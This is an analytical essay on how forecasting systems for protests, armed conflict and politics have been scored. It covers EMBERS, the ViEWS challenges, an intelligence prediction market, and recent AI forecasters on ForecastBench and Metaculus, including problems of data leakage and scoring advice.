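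Quality is scored from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, the place, the type of protest and the group. Suppose an alert forecast a peaceful march by teachers over wages in Guadalajara on May 10, and the march took place on May 12 in another city in the same state. The alert would get 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the place and 1 each for the type of protest and the group, for a total of 3.38. If truck drivers had instead rioted over fuel prices at the other end of Mexico on May 17, the basic rules would still have allowed the match, with a quality of 0.67. Both matches would count equally toward precision and the hit rate.

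Lead time is the number of days between the alert and the first newspaper report, so in principle an alert sent after a protest had begun could still count as early.

IARPA set targets for each of the first three years. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, give the results.

| Measure | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
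| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.9 | 3 / 7.5 | 7 / 9.8 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Quality | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Hit rate | 50% / 80% | 65% / 65% | 80% / 79% |
| Precision | 50% / 59% | 65% / 94% | 80% / 87% |

EMBERS met 11 of the 15 targets. It missed the quality target every year, although its average of 3.4 in the third year means most matches were much closer than the rules required.

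The probability targets were too easy at first. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, and EMBERS passed the first target with 0.72, although labeling every alert 50 percent would have earned 0.75. In all three years, EMBERS scored slightly lower than it would have by giving every alert the same probability, equal to the share of alerts that proved right that year. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the comparison suggests that the individual probabilities added little.

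The builders also compared EMBERS with a simple rule that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the previous three months. The system's average quality score was about 0.4 points higher than the rule's, and one point higher when the places had to be close together. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS led by nearly 0.5 points in months with unusually large waves of protest, such as June 2013, but the rule did about as well in quieter months. This is stronger evidence than most earlier systems had, because the forecasts were live and were compared with a baseline.

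Much of EMBERS's success came from finding announcements of planned protests. Organizers of a big march have to publicize the time and place, and one of the EMBERS models searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a future date. That model produced about 68 percent of the alerts during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013. Such alerts would be useful to police or an embassy, but finding a published plan is easier than predicting unrest that nobody has planned.

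EMBERS missed the start of those Brazilian protests, which a small rise in bus fares had set off, and caught only their growth and spread. Muthiah and colleagues describe two other large misses:

- In Mexico, the system expected a nationwide protest on December 1, 2014, but missed its size and the cities involved. Protesters had been writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software couldn't read.
- In Brazil in March 2015, it failed to forecast a sudden rise to about a million protesters. The team had recently switched to new software for reading dates, which didn't support Portuguese, and had adapted it by translating the Spanish rules.

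A live score includes the bad month, whereas a test on past data would probably not have shown the second failure, because the team would have fixed the software and rerun the test.

### The ViEWS competitions

EMBERS forecast events that happen hundreds of times a month. The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, has organized competitions to forecast the number of people killed in armed conflict, which is rarer. In the first competition, teams predicted how much the number of deaths would change.

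Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that always predicting no change beat most of the models on common measures. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the think tank fp21, instead reports that every entry beat the simple models. The two accounts may rely on different measures, but the first is safer to trust because Hegre and his colleagues ran the competition.

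For the 2023/24 challenge, the organizers changed the task to require a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, instead of a single best guess. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. A single best guess is nearly useless for early warning because about 87 percent of country-months have no deaths, so the best guess is usually zero even for a country heading toward war.

The teams used data through April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and submitted their final forecasts by June 23, 2024. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program supplied the death counts, and the ViEWS team calculated the scores with published code. A committee was to judge the entries. Its members included Philip Schrodt, who had worked on ICEWS, and officials from the German foreign ministry and the United Nations.

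The main scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, its score is the difference between that number and the outcome. Suppose a country will have either 0 or 100 deaths next month. One forecaster is certain of 0, and another gives 100 deaths a 10 percent chance. If there are no deaths, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. If there are 100 deaths, the first scores 100 and the second scores 81.

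| | 0 deaths occur | 100 deaths occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain of 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% chance of 100 | 1 | 81 |

The second forecaster loses a point in each quiet month and gains 19 when violence breaks out, so the warning improves the average score if violence follows more than one time in 20. When the true risk is 1 percent, a forecaster who knows it exactly averages 0.99, and one who always says zero averages 1.00. That gap is far too small to detect in a year of forecasts, so a good early warning model could score about the same as a rule that never warns.

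The organizers provided several such rules as benchmarks. One always forecast zero deaths, and another repeated the latest monthly count with some random spread around it. A third, which they call "conflictology", treated a country's death tolls in the past 12 months as 12 equally likely forecasts for each future month. They added it after the challenge opened, so they used it only for information. One team had already entered a model based on the same idea, although such a model can't predict changes in trend.

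The challenge was only partly live. Because one year provides limited data, the organizers also collected forecasts for 2018 to 2023 and planned to weight the two sets about equally. Those six years were already over, and one team tuned its model to minimize the CRPS on the test set, according to its summary. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) compares another team's models with the benchmarks over the same six years. Such comparisons are held-out tests at best, and only the forecasts for July 2024 onward could not have benefited from hindsight. Hegre and colleagues scheduled the full comparison, including the live year, for a separate article in the fall of 2025.

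### The intelligence community's prediction market

American intelligence agencies also ran a live forecasting contest, with people instead of models. In 2010 IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on a classified network. Participants traded shares in events, using points instead of money. If a share pays 1 point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon, a price of 0.60 means the market forecasts a 60 percent chance of a test. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

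Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with the agencies' usual analysis reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the consensus of several expert analysts, and the market's administrators posted the forecasts as questions. Since the reports gave forecasts in words, five other experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, and those from the reports by 0.416.

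The market clearly did better than the reports, but neither did well. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Probability given | Market: events that happened | Reports: events that happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 1 of 33 | 4 of 19 |
| 20–40% | 4 of 35 | 1 of 29 |
| 40–60% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 22 |
| 60–80% | 4 of 15 | 8 of 24 |
| 80–100% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened, and both the market and the reports overestimated the danger. Answering 18 percent every time would have given an average error of about 0.295, slightly lower than the market's. Always answering zero would have given an error of 0.18, though average error unfairly favors extreme answers. The market was much better than the reports at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, with an AUROC, estimated from the table, of about 0.82 against 0.67.

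The comparison may also have been unfair to the people who wrote the reports. The readers often disagreed about what a report meant, and on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. They had also given their own forecasts first, which may have influenced how they read the reports. Some of the error therefore came from the readers, although a policymaker would have had to interpret the same vague wording.

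The market also had newer information, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its advantage was largest for the shortest delays and almost vanished for delays of more than 50 days. If newer information explained the advantage, we'd expect it to grow with the delay.

IARPA ran a second project from 2010 to 2015, a tournament in which teams looked for the best way to combine many people's probability estimates. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that part of the gap came from the method of combining forecasts. People often summarize the result as superforecasters beating intelligence analysts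 by 30 percent, which leaves out this effect.

### Why the agencies made little use of it

One insider estimated that the market's forecasts appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its lifetime. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. None knew of any finished report that used the tournament's forecasts. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, which develops new methods but doesn't run them permanently. Funding for the market ran out in 2020.

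| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who cited it |
| --- | --- |
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The bureaucratic reasons mostly concerned incentives. No office had the job of putting the forecasts into reports, and junior analysts' views had the same standing in the market as senior analysts' views. One interviewee thought mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes.

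Accuracy alone could not have overcome those obstacles, and many people didn't know the market's forecasts were accurate. A former analyst said of the market, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed its users were bored people without a real job. Several interviewees thought a senior official asking to see the forecasts would do more to promote their use than further proof of accuracy, and 60 percent favored requiring analysts to cite them.

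The figure for transparency is surprisingly low and may understate the problem. One interviewee said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but Samotin and colleagues discuss this remark under lack of interest rather than transparency. fp21 describes an experiment that also suggests distrust matters. Among forecasters who received good advice from an algorithm, those with national security experience were more likely to ignore it and ended up less accurate than the others.

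Some of the indifference was reasonable. One interviewee said that few major decisions depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent, and another complained that the forecasters chose questions they could measure over questions that mattered to policy. The market had beaten the reports, but only 4 of the market's 15 forecasts between 60 and 80 percent had come true, and an official who knew that would have had good reason to be careful with the rest.

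Ukraine may be an exception to this pattern. A 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports that Glimt, a forecasting poll run by Sweden's defense research agency, sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence. The American market did not get that far, although Ukrainian intelligence may not act on the forecasts it receives.

### Rare crises and the effects of a warning

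Live scoring works best for frequent events, but leaders most want warning of rare ones. The Task Force counted 38 onsets of instability worldwide from 1995 to 2014, or about two a year. A live test would need roughly 40 onsets, or about 20 years, to distinguish reliably between a model that catches 80 percent of them and one that catches 60 percent. By then the builders would almost certainly have replaced the model. Even with the market's 99 questions, the comparison did not come out until 2018, though the reports dated from 2012 to 2014.

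Acting on a forecast can also lower its score. Muthiah and colleagues note that a government warned early of a protest might address the grievance, and the organizers might then call the protest off. The scorer would record a false alarm, even though the warning had helped the government avert the protest.

Even with an accurate warning, a government still has to decide how to respond. It could negotiate, wait or arrest the protest organizers. The EMBERS team acknowledged that both democratic and authoritarian governments could abuse such a system. To choose well, a leader needs to know what would follow from each option, but a live test can score only the forecast for the option the leader chose, because nobody sees what the others would have led to.

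## The evidence offered for AI forecasters and advisors

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a forecast for almost any political event a user can describe. In live tests during 2026, the best were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on questions that settled within a few months. Tests on past events are less trustworthy because a model may already have read about the outcome. Researchers have only begun to test whether these systems can predict the consequences of a decision, which is what a leader wants from an advisor.

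### Testing a language model on the past

Developers train language models on large collections of text, including news reports and online discussions. If some of that text was written after an event, the model can reproduce the outcome when a tester asks for a forecast. Telling the model to answer as if it were still 2020 doesn't remove the information, and a tester can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model inferred the outcome or drew it from the training text. This form of leakage is called training-data contamination. It is harder to fix than the leakage in the civil war studies because few testers could afford to retrain a large language model on older text alone.

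Testers therefore prefer events from after the model's cutoff date, which its developer gives as the end of its training text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how this precaution can fail. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a visit in October. They suggest treating the model's release date as the cutoff instead.

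Many forecasting systems also search for news, which creates another leak. Testers can ask a search engine for pages from before a certain date, but the dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from January through September 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, an organization of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. One result was dated January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won in October. The ranking of results can also leak information, because today's search engine reflects what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

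The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The tester must already know the answer, and she would have turned 100 in 2026, so it can only be no. Paleka and colleagues found that, for similar reasons, at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set and at least 10 percent in another needed no forecasting. In a third set, generated by researchers from news articles, even weak classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time. One of its questions asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

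A small leak can change a close comparison, though Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have proved that any published score is too high. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, discusses the AIA Forecaster, a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for expert human forecasters. The test used two rounds of questions that had already settled, and the developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of the search results. If leaks had turned an average score of 0.2 into a perfect 0 on 1.5 percent of the questions, they would account for the whole lead of 0.003. The developers also ran a live test on 64 prediction markets but considered it too small to distinguish their system from the market consensus.

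### Forecasts of armed conflict

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 on monthly forecasts for five countries. For each month, the model had to choose one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimate the number of deaths. The researchers also derived a label from each death estimate. They ran the test once with only what the model had learned in training and once with retrieved information.

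| Country | Chosen label right, memory only | Derived label right: memory / retrieval | Average error in deaths: memory / retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethiopia | 27% | 73% / 73% | 447 / 447 |
| Sudan | 75% | 75% / 73% | 513 / 518 |
| Somalia | 17% | 83% / 83% | 326 / 363 |
| Israel | 41% | 46% / 46% | 218 / 94 |
| Iran | 47% | 75% / 52% | 176 / 97 |

The published precision suggests that GPT-4's 75 percent accuracy for Sudan is less impressive than it looks. Averaged over the four labels, precision was 18.64 percent, exactly a quarter of the accuracy. We would expect this if GPT-4 gave the same label every month, because the three unused labels would each count as zero. Its accuracy would then be the share of months to which that label applied, and a rule that always gave that label, without using any data on Sudan, could have matched it.

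Retrieval roughly halved the error in predicted deaths for Israel and Iran but didn't help for the other three countries. For Iran, however, it lowered the accuracy of the derived labels from 75 to 52 percent, so whether it seemed to help or harm depended on the measure. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so these results shouldn't count against newer systems.

A more recent paper, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), tests forecasts over shorter periods. It gives a model 60 days of data on a conflict and asks it to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130 percent of the two-week baseline. The 310 test cases come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. Violence escalated in 21 percent of them, so always answering "no" would be right 79 percent of the time. The threshold also treats a rise from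 10 deaths to 14 like a rise from 1,000 to 1,400.

The design includes another 300 cases from 12 countries that the developers hadn't used, a precaution that DARPA's test of ICEWS lacked. But the data for each case include forecasts from two conventional statistical models. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of the language model's own skill unless the language model also beat those two models, just as the expected-utility model had to beat the weighted mean.

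### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known live comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the comparison uses "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as stock prices or counts of violent events. The other half uses "market questions" from prediction platforms, which are more often about one-off events.

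AI systems have been catching up quickly. In an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected at the time that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

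The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values don't prove equal accuracy, because they are also consistent with a small human lead.

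The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the superforecasters and the newest AI systems have answered different questions. Their ranking therefore depends on a statistical extrapolation that the institute says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this more sharply, objecting that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The objection is sound, even though the company has an interest in the outcome. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would provide much better evidence than the extrapolation.

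Market questions also have a simple baseline, which is to copy the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many improved on it. Of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August 11, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores may therefore owe a good deal to the price, which other people's bets had set.

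ForecastBench is also a weak test of political forecasting. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 of its questions. Only 335, or 5 percent, were about politics and governance, and all of those came from prediction platforms, where they made up 17 percent of the questions. Another 3,353, or 52 percent, were about security and defense, but 3,220 of these were template questions about conflict data, such as whether violence in a region would increase. A system can answer many template questions well by looking up how often such increases happen. Such answers are useful for monitoring a war, but forecasting how a coalition government will collapse requires different knowledge.

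### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems, or bots, with people on the same questions at about the same time. Teams and individuals enter bots, and Metaculus enters some of its own. Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the questions without showing their forecasts to the bots. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so that no bot is chosen because it was lucky on the shared questions. It then combines each group's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

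*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. Zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
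| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to put down to chance, but the small further gain in summer could be due to chance. In spring, the 95 percent range for the score was −4.9 to 2.4, over 99 questions. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a wider range, from roughly −6.5 to 6, so either side could have had a modest real advantage.

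Other measures favored the Pros. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won some of the others by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in spring, although only four did in summer. The result also depends on choosing good bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the score dropped to −12.08. A government that bought an average bot would have got much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

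In spring, the bots led by 3.5 points on questions with a numerical answer, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Political questions often take one of the latter two forms. Metaculus lists politics, geopolitics and elections among its 17 categories but doesn't give their shares of the questions, so its overall score can't be read as a score for politics.

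AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. On August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such rankings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. His caution carries some weight because he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results are consistent with AI equaling the best people, but neither shows a clear AI lead over the experts.

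### How quickly a record builds up, and how quickly it expires

An AI system can answer thousands of questions in a few days, so it can be tested on live forecasts much faster than the older systems could. A live test of the Task Force's model would have needed about 20 years. ForecastBench gives a new system a preliminary ranking after at least 225 dataset questions have settled, typically about ten days after the system enters. Its main ranking takes 50 days.

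But AI forecasters can be tested quickly only on questions that resolve quickly, and civil wars and coups are still rare. Many questions can also depend on only a few independent events. Suppose that 50 questions about American policy all depend on which party wins an election, and that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50 percent on each question gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win gets 0 if that party wins and 1 if it loses. The second forecaster's expected score is worse, at 0.5, but they have an even chance of beating the first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top system on a leaderboard may owe its place to this kind of luck. This becomes more likely as more systems enter.

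Each new version also needs its own track record. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same instructions in spring 2026, so the main difference between many of them was the model. The best used GPT-5.1 and scored 11.3 points, while a similar bot with the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not be worse, but a buyer couldn't assume the update had improved the forecasts.

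For forecasts two years ahead, the Task Force's target, a company could replace its model several times before the outcome of the first question was known. The client would then have a reliable record for a system it no longer used. Testing the new version on the old questions doesn't solve this problem, because its training text may include the answers.

### Political forecasts from AI companies

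Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who study American democracy, puts vendors' forecasts on record. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists dated forecasts from three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of Metaculus users and academic experts. It includes the companies' explanations and keeps questions visible after they settle or Metaculus cancels them, so a company cannot quietly drop its failures.

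These forecasts are a good start but not yet evidence of accuracy, because they come without scores. A fair comparison would also have to allow for the Metaculus users' eight extra weeks of news, since their forecasts are from August 11 and Mantic's are from June 16. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) describes the survey of 568 political scientists that produced the experts' forecasts. Those forecasts cover only six of the events, too few to reliably separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

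Bright Line Watch, Metaculus and ForecastBench can all be more open than the CIA was about the expected-utility model, since outsiders can see the questions. But this evidence is not a client's review, and an agency would still need to know how well the systems forecast on its own questions, including those that depend on classified information.

Some claims about commercial systems also rest on guesses about how far they lead ordinary chatbots. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used an estimated lead of nine months to place the best systems at about 31 points, against 36 for top professionals. That estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it too low. By November, Alexander put the lead at about six months. An agency could measure the lead more reliably by entering commercial systems and ordinary chatbots in the same live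 test.

### From an index to real work

A forecast score measures only part of an advisor's job, which also includes finding the relevant facts, noticing what matters and explaining it. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent of the available points.

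In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next versions of both models and four other models. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

None of this was political advice, but a government that picked a model for its high index score couldn't assume the model would do an agency's work as well as the agency's own staff. It would be sensible for an agency to test models on samples of its own work, graded by people who don't know which model produced each result.

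### Why advice is harder to score

De Neufville argues that a single probability is often of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would change that likelihood. AI systems can explore many alternatives cheaply, and the three companies in Bright Line Watch's comparison already sell conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a market crash if the Democrats win an election.

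The AI systems of late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to a Forecasting Research Institute test that Alexander describes. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was preparing a new benchmark, so it is too early to extend the parity results for ordinary questions to conditional ones.

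Even a correct conditional forecast can be bad advice. In a hypothetical set of 100 border disputes, for example, governments mostly send mediators to the dangerous ones.

| | Mediators sent | No mediators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe disputes | 16 wars in 40 (40%) | 6 wars in 10 (60%) |
| Mild disputes | 1 war in 10 (10%) | 8 wars in 40 (20%) |
| All disputes | 17 wars in 50 (34%) | 14 wars in 50 (28%) |

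If mediators go to a dispute of unknown severity, the chance of war is 34 percent, compared with 28 percent if they don't. Both forecasts are accurate and would score well. The chance is higher with mediators because they go more often to severe disputes, but mediation lowers the risk in both severe and mild ones. A leader who concluded from these forecasts that mediation causes wars would keep the mediators at home and raise the risk. The leader needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much sending mediators would change the chance of war.

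Alexander suggests building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. For example, the AI system would forecast severe and mild disputes separately. Ten yes-or-no factors like severity produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster to work through, but not for a computer. The method works only if the factors include everything important that affects both the decision and the outcome. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works.

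Scoring is the harder problem, because only the forecast for the option the leader chooses can be checked. Suppose an AI advisor puts the risk of war in a severe dispute at 40 percent with mediators and 60 percent without them. The leader sends mediators, and no war follows. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, but the second can't be scored. An advisor that had put the risk without mediators at 95 percent would have the same record, even if it had greatly exaggerated the benefit of sending them.

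With enough similar disputes, researchers could randomly assign mediators to some and compare the outcomes with those of the rest. They would need nearly 200 severe disputes to reliably detect a fall in risk from 60 to 40 percent. No leader faces that many, and few would agree to choose at random how to handle one.

The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore trying the strategy game *Freeciv*. A researcher can save a game, change one decision and replay from the same point to see both outcomes. Alexander expects the results to give at least a first idea of how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. That assumes the gap is similar in politics. *Freeciv* has fixed rules and lets a tester replay the same crisis hundreds of times, whereas a real opponent may respond in a way no earlier case suggested.
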